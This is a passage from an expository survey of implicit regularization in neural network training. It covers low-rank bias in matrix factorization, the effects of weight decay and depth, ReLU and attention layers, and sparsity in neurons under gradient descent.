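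In all these results, training also selects the same subset of input coordinates for every example. Hidden unit $i$ of the standard two-layer diagonal network multiplies $x_i$ by a weight. If that weight stays near zero, the unit contributes almost nothing on any example, and if it grows, the unit is active whenever $x_i$ is nonzero. This is the first property in the earlier table, few nonzero parameters. Dictionary-like features require many directions to remain available, with different ones active on different examples, and the mirror-descent argument does not show that training produces this.

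## Low-rank solutions from products of matrices

Matrix completion is the task of filling in the missing entries of a partly observed matrix. For example, the rows might be people, the columns films, and the observed entries their ratings. Infinitely many matrices agree with the observed entries, so choosing one requires a further preference, and a natural one is for low rank. In a rank-1 matrix, each rating is one number for the person times one number for the film, and a rank-5 matrix is a sum of five such matrices. Minimizing the nuclear norm is a practical substitute for minimizing the rank, just as minimizing the L1 norm of a vector is for minimizing its number of nonzero entries. It recovers a low-rank matrix exactly if enough entries are known and the matrix meets some technical conditions.

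Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, found that gradient descent can do much the same without any penalty. They wrote an unknown symmetric matrix as $X=UU^\top$ and trained $U$, which was as large as $X$, so the factorization did not limit the rank. In one experiment, they tried to recover a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random linear measurements, far fewer than its 1,275 independent entries. Gradient descent with small steps, started near zero, recovered the matrix well, and the nuclear norm of its solution was close to the smallest possible. With only 25 measurements, too few to recover the matrix, it still tended toward solutions of low nuclear norm.

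Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that the match becomes exact in the limit. Let gradient flow start from $\alpha X_0$, where $X_0$ has full rank, and let $\alpha$ go to zero. If the solutions converge to a matrix that fits the data, then according to the conjecture this matrix has the smallest nuclear norm of all positive semidefinite solutions, meaning symmetric ones with no negative eigenvalues. (A matrix of the form $UU^\top$ is always positive semidefinite.)

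They proved the special case in which the measurement matrices commute. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries of $X$, with weights in a symmetric matrix $A_i$, and the proof requires $A_iA_j=A_jA_i$ for every pair. Commuting symmetric matrices share a basis of eigenvectors. If $X$ starts as a multiple of the identity, it stays diagonal in this basis, and each eigenvalue of $X$ is the square of one parameter. The problem is then a diagonal linear network, so the L1 result for such networks applies to the eigenvalues of $X$, whose L1 norm is the nuclear norm of $X$.

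When the measurements do not commute, the proof fails because the order of the steps matters. Small steps forward and then back along two directions can add up to movement in a third, much as a car can shift sideways into a parking space although its wheels only roll forward and back. The solution then depends on more than the accumulated gradient. Most matrix completion problems have measurements that do not commute, because two observed off-diagonal entries in the same row are enough to cause this.

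### Why large singular values grow faster

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) studied how the singular values of a product of any number of matrices, $W=W_N\cdots W_1$, change during training. It assumed a balanced start, $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}=W_jW_j^\top$, which holds approximately when all the weights start near zero. Every layer then has the same singular values, and the singular values of the product are their $N$-th powers.

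The growth rate follows from the chain rule. Along one singular direction, each layer contributes a factor $w$, so $\sigma=w^N$. Let $g$ be the slope of the error as $\sigma$ changes. Each layer's factor then moves at the rate $-w^{N-1}g$, and the product moves $Nw^{N-1}$ times as fast as the factor. For the $r$-th singular value, this gives

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt}=-N\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/N}\,g_r,\qquad g_r=\langle\nabla L(W),\,u_rv_r^\top\rangle ,$$

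where $u_r$ and $v_r$ are the singular vectors of $W$. At $N=2$ a singular value of 1 moves 100 times as fast as one of 0.01 under the same gradient. At $N=3$ it moves about 460 times as fast.

The coefficients of a diagonal network obey the same equation, but their directions are fixed in advance. In a product of matrices, the singular vectors also move, and Arora and colleagues showed that they can stop moving only when they align with the singular vectors of the gradient. The data therefore help determine the directions in which the solution is sparse.

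Suppose the target has singular values 2 and 1, every entry is observed, and the network has two layers. If the singular vectors already match the target's, each singular value follows $\sigma'=2\sigma(s-\sigma)$, where $s$ is its target. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, give the exact solution, and with both values starting at 0.001 it produces these numbers:

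| Time | Target 2 | Target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.007 |
| 1.9 | 1.00 | 0.043 |
| 2.5 | 1.83 | 0.13 |
| 3.45 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.96 |

At time 1.9 the larger singular value is halfway to its target and the smaller one is still near zero, so the matrix is close to rank 1. The order of growth doesn't affect the final matrix here, because there is only one solution when every entry is observed. When entries are missing, the order can affect the final matrix, because training may stop before the smaller singular values have grown, as it does in a diagonal network.

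Depth widens the gap between singular values. Suppose a single measurement weights one singular value twice as heavily as another, and both start at 0.001. When the favored value reaches 1, the other has reached 0.5 with no factorization, 0.032 with two layers and 0.006 with three. With three or more layers, the slower value has a ceiling, and in this example it never exceeds 0.008, however large the other becomes.

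Arora and colleagues saw the effect of depth in experiments on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. Every depth they tried recovered the matrix when many entries were observed, but three and four layers did much better than two when there were few. Smaller starting weights improved the two-layer solutions but made no visible difference to the deeper ones. This fits the weaker dependence on initialization in deeper diagonal networks.

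### Nuclear norm or rank

These experiments cast doubt on the conjecture. When the observed entries were too few for nuclear norm minimization to recover the matrix, gradient descent found solutions with a higher nuclear norm than necessary and a lower effective rank. Effective rank here is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values:

$$\mathrm{erank}(W)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\rho_i\ln\rho_i\Big),\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

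The effective rank equals $k$ if $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and it approaches 1 as one singular value comes to dominate. With many observations, the lowest-rank solution is usually also the one with the smallest nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues suggest that the earlier evidence for the conjecture came largely from such cases.

Li and colleagues found a counterexample, a 4 × 4 symmetric matrix with three observed entries above the diagonal: 1 in position (1,3), and 100 in positions (1,4) and (2,3). The solution with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2, contains only 1s and 100s, and has a nuclear norm of 400. Gradient flow from an infinitesimal start finds a rank-1 solution with a nuclear norm of 20,002. The rows of a rank-1 matrix are proportional, so the unobserved entry (2,4) has to be 10,000. Whether that is a sensible guess depends on where the numbers come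 from; it would be absurd if they were ratings out of 100.

They also proposed a replacement for the conjecture, an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning. It starts from the zero matrix and finds the direction in which adding a rank-1 piece lowers the error fastest. It gives $U$ one tiny column in that direction and trains until the error stops falling. If the data still don't fit, it adds another column, chosen the same way, and trains all the columns together. Older greedy methods for the same problem freeze the pieces they have already found, or only adjust how much of each to use, but this algorithm keeps training them.

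Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow follows the first phase of this algorithm as the starting weights shrink, provided that a single direction is best at the start. If the rank-1 matrix from this phase fits the data, training ends there. They proved a similar result for the later phases under further assumptions about how the path approaches each resting point. In experiments on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with 30 percent of its entries observed, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely as the starting weights shrank.

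The approach to the limit can be slow. When the two strongest directions have strengths 2 and 1, as in the worked example, the bound on the distance between the two paths shrinks only as the fifth root of the starting size, so making the bound ten times smaller requires a starting matrix 100,000 times smaller. For three or more layers, Li and colleagues found a much weaker dependence on the starting size, but their proof covers only the early part of training from a scaled identity matrix.

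In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) ruled out all norms at once with a 2 × 2 problem. The observed entries are the two off-diagonal ones, both 1, and the lower right one, which is 0:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}x&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Setting $x=0$ makes both singular values 1, which gives the smallest nuclear norm (2) and the largest effective rank (2). With $x=10$, the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank is 1.06. No value of $x$ makes the rank exactly 1, but a large enough $x$ brings the matrix arbitrarily close to rank 1.

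Every solution has determinant $-1$. But during training from a balanced start, the determinant can't change sign, because a singular value slows to a halt as it approaches zero. A random start gives a positive determinant half the time, and then $W_{11}W_{22}$ must stay larger than $W_{12}W_{21}$. As training brings $W_{12}W_{21}$ toward 1 and $W_{22}$ toward 0, $W_{11}$ must grow without bound. Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity, while its effective rank falls toward 1.

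This result holds at any depth of at least two if the error goes to zero. Razin and Cohen proved that the error goes to zero for two layers started from a scaled identity matrix, but in other cases they only observed it in experiments. Their example doesn't strictly refute the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues, which applies only if the solutions converge. But the effect doesn't require the lower right entry to be exactly zero. If that entry is 0.01, a positive determinant forces $x$ to be at least 100 in the limit, while the nuclear norm is smallest when $x$ is near zero.

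Gradient descent doesn't always minimize the rank either. Suppose the only observed entries of a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix are the two on the diagonal, both equal to 1. With $X=UU^\top$, each entry of $X$ is the inner product of two rows of $U$. The gradient on each row is a multiple of that row, so training changes the rows' lengths but not their directions. The missing entry therefore ends up as the cosine of the angle between the two rows at initialization. The all-ones matrix fits the data and has rank 1, but a random start almost never leads to it. Minimizing the nuclear norm doesn't single out a solution, since the norm is 2 for every positive semidefinite solution. The theorem of Li and colleagues excludes this problem because two directions tie for the fastest growth at the start.

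So far, the greedy description fits the evidence better than the minimization of any norm. But it describes the path training takes and doesn't give a quantity, like the penalty for diagonal networks, that one could calculate for each solution to predict which one training will find.

### What weight decay adds

Engineers usually train with weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. For a product of $L$ matrices, it has the same effect as in a diagonal network, with singular values in place of coefficients. The cheapest way to build a singular value $\sigma$ is to split it evenly, so that each layer contributes $\sigma^{1/L}$ and pays $\sigma^{2/L}$. The smallest total penalty for a matrix $A$ is therefore

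$$\min_{W_L\cdots W_1=A}\ \sum_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_F^2=L\sum_i\sigma_i(A)^{2/L},$$

where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. At $L=2$ this is twice the nuclear norm, so with two layers weight decay does minimize what Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent minimizes by itself.

The weight decay penalty favors low rank more strongly when there are more layers. In the last example, the identity matrix and the all-ones matrix both fit the two diagonal entries, and their singular values are $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$. With two layers, both matrices have a penalty of 4. With three layers, the penalty is 6 for the identity and 4.8 for the all-ones matrix, and with ten layers it is 20 and 11.5. Without weight decay, however, gradient flow from scaled identity matrices keeps the product diagonal and ends at the identity at every depth. Arora and colleagues used a problem of this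 type to show that the implicit bias of a deep factorization is not the corresponding weight decay penalty.

*Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) approximates the penalty for very deep products as $L$ times the rank, plus twice the logarithm of the product of the nonzero singular values. Rank therefore matters most, and the sizes of the singular values distinguish between solutions of equal rank. With three or more layers, however, the penalty is no longer convex. According to *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023), the training loss can then have several local minima of different ranks, including some with a higher rank than the matrix one wants to recover.

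Nonlinear networks have no such explicit formula, but some of the same effects appear. *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks* (2022) studies networks with one ReLU layer and several linear layers. As linear layers are added, weight decay pushes the learned function toward being nearly constant in all but a few input directions. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) reports that depth also changes the penalty in nonlinear networks, and that the penalty is still nonconvex beyond two layers.

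Other recent papers use the formula. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) includes the low-rank effect in bounds on how well a network will do on new data. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) applies it to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and starts to generalize only much later. The paper attributes the slow stage to this penalty on the singular values. It proves its results for linear networks, and for ReLU networks only once the pattern of active neurons on the data has stopped changing.

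### ReLU networks

The bias toward low rank in linear networks can fail to carry over to ReLU networks, even with only two neurons and two training examples. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, took two-dimensional inputs and outputs of length 1, with the outputs pointing along different lines. The second layer must then have rank 2, but they proved that the first layer can have rank 1 for almost any such data if the two neurons point in opposite directions, so that each responds to just one of the inputs.

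Gradient flow doesn't find this solution when the inputs are more than 90 degrees apart. Once a neuron responds to only one input, its weights can move only along that input. The small initial weights have to grow to fit the data, so the two neurons end up pointing roughly toward the two inputs. The inputs are less than 180 degrees apart, and Timor and colleagues show that the neurons can't end up pointing in exactly opposite directions either, so the first layer has rank 2 if training reaches zero error.

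The solution can also be far from rank 1. Timor and colleagues prove that this happens with a probability of at least 22 percent when the inputs are 120 degrees apart and the second layer starts at zero. In simulations with inputs just over 90 degrees apart, 79 of 288 runs reached negligible error, and none of these had a stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value) near 1. They say that rank minimization fails for "most" datasets of this size, but their proof covers half of them if the inputs are spread uniformly around the circle.

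Low rank also has little to do with sparse activity in this example. Each neuron fires on exactly one of the two inputs in both the rank-1 solution and the rank-2 solutions covered by the probability bound, so measuring activation sparsity on the training data would not distinguish them.

Timor and colleagues also proved a positive result for deep ReLU networks with a single output. If a shallow network fits the data, a deeper one can compute the same function by using scaled-down copies of the shallow network's layers, followed by a long chain of single neurons that scale the output back up. This keeps the squared weights per layer small, and each added layer has rank 1. The deep network that fits the data with the smallest total squared weights can't have a larger total than this construction, which forces its layers to be close to rank 1 on average. If a three-layer network fits the data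 with a Frobenius norm of at most 3 in each layer, the bound on the average square root of the stable rank is 1.7 for a six-layer network and 1.1 for a 30-layer one. Because the bound is on the average, a few layers can still have high rank.

It also assumes that training finds the fit with the smallest weights. Nobody has shown that gradient flow on the squared error does this by itself, although weight decay pushes it toward such a fit. For classification with the logistic loss, Lyu and Li, and also Ji and Telgarsky, proved that the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of the max-margin problem. Such a point need not be a global optimum, and the result of Timor and colleagues applies to global optima.

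In *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022) found a setting in which every stationary point is the best solution. They train only the first layer of a two-layer network with leaky ReLU activations, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. The training inputs must be nearly perpendicular to each other. For random Gaussian inputs, this requires the number of dimensions to be roughly the square of the number of examples, or about a million dimensions for a thousand examples.

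Under these conditions, all neurons with a positive output weight converge to one direction and all those with a negative output weight to another, so the weight matrix has rank at most 2. The decision boundary is then a hyperplane, so the network learns only a linear rule for separating the classes, despite its nonlinear activations. These activations aren't sparse, since a leaky ReLU outputs zero only when its input is zero.

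The proof covers the limit of infinite training time, but Frei and colleagues also show that a single step of gradient descent can reduce the stable rank to a constant if the network uses a smoothed leaky ReLU and the initial weights are small enough. They then trained networks with 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images that doesn't meet the condition on the inputs. With a common default initialization, the stable rank never fell below 74. With a smaller initialization, it quickly dropped to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit.

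Ji and Telgarsky proved that when gradient flow trains a deep linear classifier with a single output on the logistic loss, every layer approaches rank 1. Gradient flow keeps $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}-W_lW_l^\top$ constant for each pair of adjacent layers. The logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit, so this constant becomes negligible in comparison, and adjacent layers come to have nearly the same singular values. The last layer is a single row, so it has rank 1. The layer before it must then approach rank 1 too, and so on back to the input.

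Le and Jegelka (2022), in *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon*, extended the argument to networks with any arrangement of ReLU layers, as long as the last few layers are linear. They assume that the signs of the weights eventually stop changing. If the weights in the final linear layers grow without limit, those layers are biased toward low rank, though the bound depends on the architecture and may not guarantee rank 1. The argument doesn't extend to the ReLU layers themselves in general. Two neurons that are active on different examples receive gradients from different data, so the matrix quantity that links adjacent layers is no longer constant. For each neuron, only the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays constant. Le and Jegelka can recover the matrix version for groups of neurons that are active on all the training examples,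 but those neurons behave linearly on that data.

### Attention layers

Transformers contain products of matrices even without purely linear layers. In an attention head, the product $W_KW_Q^\top$ determines which positions in the text the head reads from, and $W_VW_O^\top$ determines what it copies from them. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) studied a simplified transformer in which each of these four matrices is diagonal and only the attention weights are trained. If the weights start at a small size $\alpha$, training proceeds in stages. Each stage begins with a plateau whose length is proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$, after which the rank of one product in one head quickly increases by at most one.

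The rank of a diagonal matrix is the number of its nonzero entries, so this theorem also describes coordinates that become active one at a time. It extends the results on diagonal networks by allowing the rest of the model to be nonlinear. The output may be any sufficiently smooth function of the products of the weights, which allows for the softmax in attention. But the proof needs stronger assumptions about the path of training, such as that no two coordinates become active at the same moment and that each resting point is stable. It also excludes ReLU activations, and losses such as cross-entropy if they make the weights grow without limit.

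Boix-Adserà and colleagues then trained vision transformers, and a GPT-2 language model on Wikipedia text, without these simplifications. They used cross-entropy and Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and measured the stable rank of the change in each product since initialization. The stable rank of the change rose gradually during training but stayed low compared with that of the initial matrices. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, smaller initial weights led to lower-rank changes. Because the initial matrices are random and usually have high rank, the trained matrices can have high rank even when the change is low-rank. The experiments therefore support a bias toward low-rank changes to the weights, which is weaker than a bias toward low-rank weights.

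Weight decay acts on the whole product, including the part left over from initialization. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, showed that it substantially lowers the rank of both attention products in practice. This happened even in online training, where the model never sees the same example twice, so the effect doesn't depend on overfitting a fixed training set. They also found that the lower rank can make language models worse, and that setting weight decay separately for the attention layers helped.

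## Few distinct neurons in two-layer networks

In a two-layer ReLU network, a neuron with input weights $w$ and output weight $a$ adds $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$ to the output. This term is again a product of parameters. Such products bias gradient descent toward few nonzero coefficients in diagonal networks and few singular directions in matrix factorizations. In two-layer networks, they can bias it toward few distinct neurons, meaning few different directions among the vectors $w$.

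### From squared weights to an L1 norm over neurons

Multiplying $w$ by a positive number and dividing $a$ by the same number leaves the neuron's output unchanged, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for $c>0$. As *Representation Costs in Data Science* points out, the same function can therefore have arbitrarily large parameters. The sum of squared weights does have a minimum over these rescalings, though:

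$$\tfrac12\left(a^2+\|w\|^2\right)=|a|\,\|w\|+\tfrac12\left(|a|-\|w\|\right)^2\ \ge\ |a|\,\|w\| .$$

The two sides are equal when $|a|=\|w\|$. With $a=8$ and $\|w\|=0.5$, for example, the left side is about 32. Dividing $a$ by 4 and multiplying $w$ by 4 makes $|a|$ and $\|w\|$ both 2, and the left side falls to 4, which equals $|a|\,\|w\|$.

Each neuron has a unit direction $u_j=w_j/\|w_j\|$ and a signed size $c_j=a_j\|w_j\|$, so the network computes $\sum_jc_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_j\cdot x)$. When the weights are rescaled to minimize their sum of squares without changing this function, half that sum is $\sum_j|c_j|$, the L1 norm of the sizes. An L2 penalty on the weights therefore becomes an L1 penalty on the neuron sizes. The coefficients of a two-layer diagonal network also get an L1 penalty, but they correspond to a fixed list of input coordinates, while a neuron here can have any direction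 in the input space.

Different sets of neurons can compute the same function. The variation norm of a function is the smallest total size among all of them:

$$\|f\|_{\mathrm{var}}=\inf\Big\{\sum_j|c_j|\ :\ f(x)=\sum_jc_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_j\cdot x),\ \|u_j\|=1\Big\}.$$

The sum can have infinitely many terms, and it then becomes an integral over directions. The linear function $x_1$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$, which has a total size of 2, and no other choice of neurons has a smaller total. Directions 60 degrees to either side of the $x_1$ axis, along with their opposites, can also produce $x_1$, because the components perpendicular to the axis cancel. This takes four neurons of size 1, for a total of 4.

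de Dios and Bruna (2020), in *On Sparsity in Overparametrised Shallow ReLU Networks*, explain that weight decay and a direct penalty on $\sum_j|c_j|$ lead to this same norm on functions. Weight decay therefore favors a small variation norm explicitly. Without weight decay, one has to show that training itself has this preference, and the clearest proof concerns classification.

### Why training widens the margin

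A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $c>0$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $c$. For a two-layer ReLU network, the power is 2. Residual connections break this property, so standard transformers are not homogeneous. As in diagonal networks, the logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit once the network classifies every example correctly, so only their direction can converge.

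Let $m_i$ be the margin of example $i$, which is the network's output times the correct label ($+1$ or $-1$), computed with the weight vector $\theta$ scaled to length 1. For large weights, example $i$ contributes about $e^{-\|\theta\|^2m_i}$ to the loss. If $\|\theta\|^2=100$, an example with margin 0.1 contributes about $5\times10^{-5}$ and one with margin 0.2 only about $2\times10^{-9}$. Almost all of the gradient therefore comes from the examples with the smallest margins, so training mainly increases those margins.

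Lyu and Li's theorem makes this precise for homogeneous networks, but it guarantees only a stationary point of the max-margin problem for a given L2 norm of the weights. For example, if all neurons start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients, so the network behaves like a single neuron throughout training.

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for two layers. In the limit of infinite width, the classifier that gradient flow finds solves

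$$\max_{\|f\|_{\mathrm{var}}\le1}\ \min_i\ y_if(x_i),$$

up to a rescaling of $f$. This is the global optimum. The problem is not convex in the weights, but it is convex in the sizes $c_j$ if every direction is available as a neuron, because $f$ is linear in those sizes.

The theorem requires the initial neurons to cover every direction. It also assumes that the distribution of the neurons over directions converges during training, as does the relative influence of each example on the gradient. Chizat and Bach leave open whether this always happens. They require a differentiable activation, such as the squared ReLU, and their version for the ordinary ReLU needs a stronger assumption. They give no bound on the training time.

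Bach and Chizat's later review, *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021), shows why the neurons must cover every direction. It proves the related result that if training converges, it can only converge to a global minimum of the loss. If it converged to something worse, adding neurons in some direction would lower the loss, and the neurons already near that direction would grow exponentially, which contradicts convergence. A finite network may have no neuron near that direction, so this argument may not apply to it.

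In practice, moderate widths often suffice. Bach and Chizat trained networks on the outputs of a four-neuron "teacher" network with two-dimensional inputs. A network with five neurons could fail to fit the teacher, but one with 20 succeeded. With 100 or 1,000 neurons, every neuron ended up at one of the teacher's four neurons.

A bound on the training time is known for a simpler case, in which each neuron keeps its initial direction and only its size changes. The network is then a diagonal linear network whose inputs are the outputs of random neurons. Chizat and Bach show that, with suitable step sizes, its smallest margin comes within about $\log t/\sqrt t$ of the best possible value after $t$ steps. But with fixed directions, the network may need an enormous number of neurons in high dimensions to approximate a function that a few neurons with the right directions would represent exactly.

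### Training both layers or only the output layer

If the hidden layer keeps its random initial weights and only the output weights change, the model is linear in its parameters. Gradient descent then finds the max-margin solution for an L2 norm of the output weights instead of an L1 norm over neurons.

The output can be written as an average, $\frac1m\sum_ja_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_j\cdot x)$, here with $m=10{,}000$. If every $a_j$ is 1, the mean of $|a_j|$ (the L1 measure) and the root mean square of $a_j$ (the L2 measure) are both 1. If one neuron has the whole total instead, its $a_j$ is 10,000 and the others are zero. The L1 measure is still 1, but the L2 measure is 100, and it grows without bound as the width increases. Training only the output layer therefore favors smooth functions that combine very many neurons.

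Chizat and Bach trained ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on two-dimensional data. Training both layers gave decision boundaries made of straight pieces, as one would expect if a few neurons dominated, while training only the output layer gave smooth curves.

Another experiment used 15-dimensional data. In the first two coordinates, the points lay in nine clusters on a 3 × 3 grid, each cluster with a random class label. The other 13 coordinates were noise. Over 20 runs, training both layers gave a lower average test error. The theory predicts this kind of advantage. Its bound on the test error contains the ratio of the inputs' size to the distance between the classes, raised to a power of roughly $(r+3)/2$. For the variation norm, $r$ can be the number of informative dimensions, which is two here, so the power is about 2.5. For the L2 norm, $r$ has to be the full input dimension, so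 the power is about 9.

In another experiment, both layers were trained from very large initial weights. The classifier first approached the solution that lazy training would give, and only later moved to the one with the smallest variation norm. The effect of a large initialization also fades slowly in diagonal classifiers.

### At most one neuron per data point

A representer theorem shows that, among all networks that fit $n$ data points with the smallest possible variation norm, at least one has $n$ neurons or fewer. *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* (Parhi and Nowak, 2020) proves a version in which the network can also add a linear function and a constant that don't count toward the norm.

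The bound follows from counting dimensions. Suppose a least-norm solution has more than $n$ neurons, and list each neuron's outputs on the data as a vector of $n$ numbers. These vectors are linearly dependent, so the sizes $c_j$ can move along some line without changing the predictions on the data. As long as no $c_j$ changes sign, $\sum_j|c_j|$ changes at a constant rate along this line. The rate must be zero, since otherwise moving in one of the two directions would reduce the norm below its minimum. We can therefore move along the line until some $c_j$ reaches zero, remove that neuron, and repeat until $n$ neurons remain.

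All the networks along that line have the same norm, so the sparse one is one of many minimizers, and a bias toward small norm does not favor it over a denser one. However, de Dios and Bruna prove that every minimizer has a finite number of distinct neurons. Suppose two neurons are active on exactly the same data points and have output weights of the same sign. A single neuron with weights $c_1u_1+c_2u_2$ can replace them on the data, and it is smaller than the two together unless they are parallel. For example, two neurons of size 1 that point 60 degrees apart have a total size of 2, while their replacement has size 1.73.

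A minimizer therefore has at most one distinct neuron for each set of data points on which a neuron can be active. For $n$ data points in $d$ dimensions, there are roughly $n^d$ such sets. With 1,000 points in 10 dimensions, that is about $10^{30}$ sets, so the guarantee for every minimizer is far weaker than that for the sparsest one.

The variation norm also does not limit the number of copies of a neuron. Replacing a neuron by $k$ copies, with both $a$ and $w$ divided by $\sqrt k$ in each copy, changes neither the function nor the sum of squared weights. A network with 10,000 active neurons can therefore have the smallest possible norm, as long as those neurons share a few directions.

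The bound of $n$ neurons is also informative only if the network has more than $n$ neurons. A language model trains on far more tokens than any of its layers has neurons, so the bound would hold automatically even if the theorem applied to such a model. The bound also depends only on the number of data points, not on how simple the target is, so it allows 1,000 neurons for 1,000 examples even if a single neuron generated them all.

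For regression, there is no general proof that gradient descent finds a least-norm function. De Dios and Bruna discuss one exception, based on work by Blanc and colleagues, in which fresh noise is added to the labels during training. This noise also favors sparsity in diagonal networks. In two-layer networks, it makes training favor a related norm, which depends on how strongly each neuron responds to the training data. De Dios and Bruna's finiteness proof extends to this norm if the neurons respond to enough of the data. Without such noise, researchers have had to follow the whole path of training in special cases.

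### Neurons turn before they grow

When training starts from very small weights, the neurons turn toward a few directions before the loss falls noticeably. This is called early alignment. Assume that each neuron starts with $|a|=\|w\|$, a balance that gradient flow preserves. Let $u$ be its direction and $s$ the sign of $a$. Then for squared error

$$\frac{d\|w\|}{dt}=s\,(u\cdot D)\,\|w\|,\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=s\,\bigl(D-(u\cdot D)\,u\bigr),$$

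$$D=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,w\cdot x_i>0}\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)\,x_i .$$

The length $\|w\|$ appears in the equation for growth but not in the equation for direction. A tiny neuron therefore turns as fast as a large one, but takes a long time to become large. Suppose $s=1$, $D$ is constant, and the neuron starts at a right angle to $D$. By the time its length has grown a thousandfold, it points within 0.06 degrees of $D$.

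While all the neurons are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, so $D$ depends only on the data and on which examples activate the neuron. There are finitely many sets of examples, so $D$ can take only finitely many directions. This is one way the condensation described earlier can arise.

Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023), in *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, analyze the case of a teacher with a single ReLU neuron and inputs within 45 degrees of it. They assume that at least one neuron with a positive output weight responds to some training example at the start. All such neurons turn toward a single direction, while those with negative output weights turn away from the data and switch off. The aligned neurons then grow together and turn toward the teacher. As the initial weights shrink to zero, the trained network approaches one in which every nonzero neuron points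 in the teacher's direction. The proof requires initial weights that are exponentially small in the number of examples. In experiments with 200 neurons and much larger initial weights, the angles between the active neurons still shrank as the initial weights were made smaller.

This network has as few distinct neurons as possible, but Chistikov and colleagues show that it doesn't always have the smallest norm. In one example, the inputs are $(1,0.4,0.8)$, $(1,-0.5,0.8)$ and $(1,0,0.9)$, and the teacher is $(1,0,0)$, so every label is 1. The teacher has size 1. Two neurons with output weights of 1 and input weights $(0.82,-0.04,0.2)$ and $(0,0.09,0)$ also fit all three examples, and their total size after rescaling is only 0.935. The smaller neuron responds only to the first input, where it corrects the larger neuron's error of 0.036.

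Gradient flow from a small enough initialization still finds the teacher's direction. This is also the better solution here, because the two-neuron network matches the teacher on the training data but not on other inputs. As in matrix factorization, training finds a simpler solution than minimizing the norm would.

### Two neurons that merge and then separate

Early alignment can also leave a network with fewer directions than it needs. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a teacher whose output is the sum of two ReLU neurons, with weight vectors of length 1 at most 90 degrees apart. They trained a network of the same form using gradient flow on the average error over Gaussian inputs, which removes any effect of a finite dataset.

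If the initial weights are small and of similar length, both neurons usually turn first toward the line halfway between the two teacher neurons. They grow together until they come close to a saddle point, where both have the same weights. If the teacher neurons are perpendicular, the merged neurons have a combined length of 1.51 and leave about 13 percent of the teacher's mean squared output unexplained. After a plateau, the small difference between their weights grows, and each neuron moves toward a different teacher neuron.

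Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow recovers the teacher from almost every starting point, whatever the scale of the initial weights. The time it spends near the saddle grows with the logarithm of the input dimension if the initial weights meet further conditions. Random weights meet these conditions with a fixed probability if they are small enough. The bias toward few directions is temporary in this example. If training stopped near the saddle, the network would represent two separate features by their average.

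### One new neuron at a time

If the inputs are perpendicular to each other, each example contributes separately to a neuron's direction. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, proved that training then becomes a sequence of jumps as the initial weights go to zero. A neuron can help fit an example only if it responds to that example at initialization and its output weight has the same sign as the label. Each neuron accumulates growth at a rate that depends on the examples it could still fit. The first neuron to reach a common threshold suddenly becomes large and fits all of its examples at once. The other neurons then turn toward the remaining examples, and the process repeats. In an experiment with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss fell in steps at the predicted times.

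The first neuron to grow usually fits about half of the examples whose labels have its sign, the next fits about half of the remainder, and so on. Suppose there are 64 positive examples, all with label 1. By Pythagoras, a single neuron that fits all of them has size $\sqrt{64}=8$, which is the smallest possible total. If each new neuron fits exactly half of the remaining examples, the total is $\sqrt{32}+\sqrt{16}+\dots+\sqrt1+\sqrt1\approx17.9$. A separate neuron for each example would give a total of 64. For labels of equal size, Town and colleagues prove that with high probability the total is at most five times the minimum.

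To reach the minimum itself, the network would need a neuron that responds to all 64 examples at initialization, which has probability $2^{-64}$ for each random neuron. Town and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Boursier and others that training misses the least-norm network with high probability unless the width is exponential in the number of examples. A width proportional to $\log n$ is already enough to fit the data.

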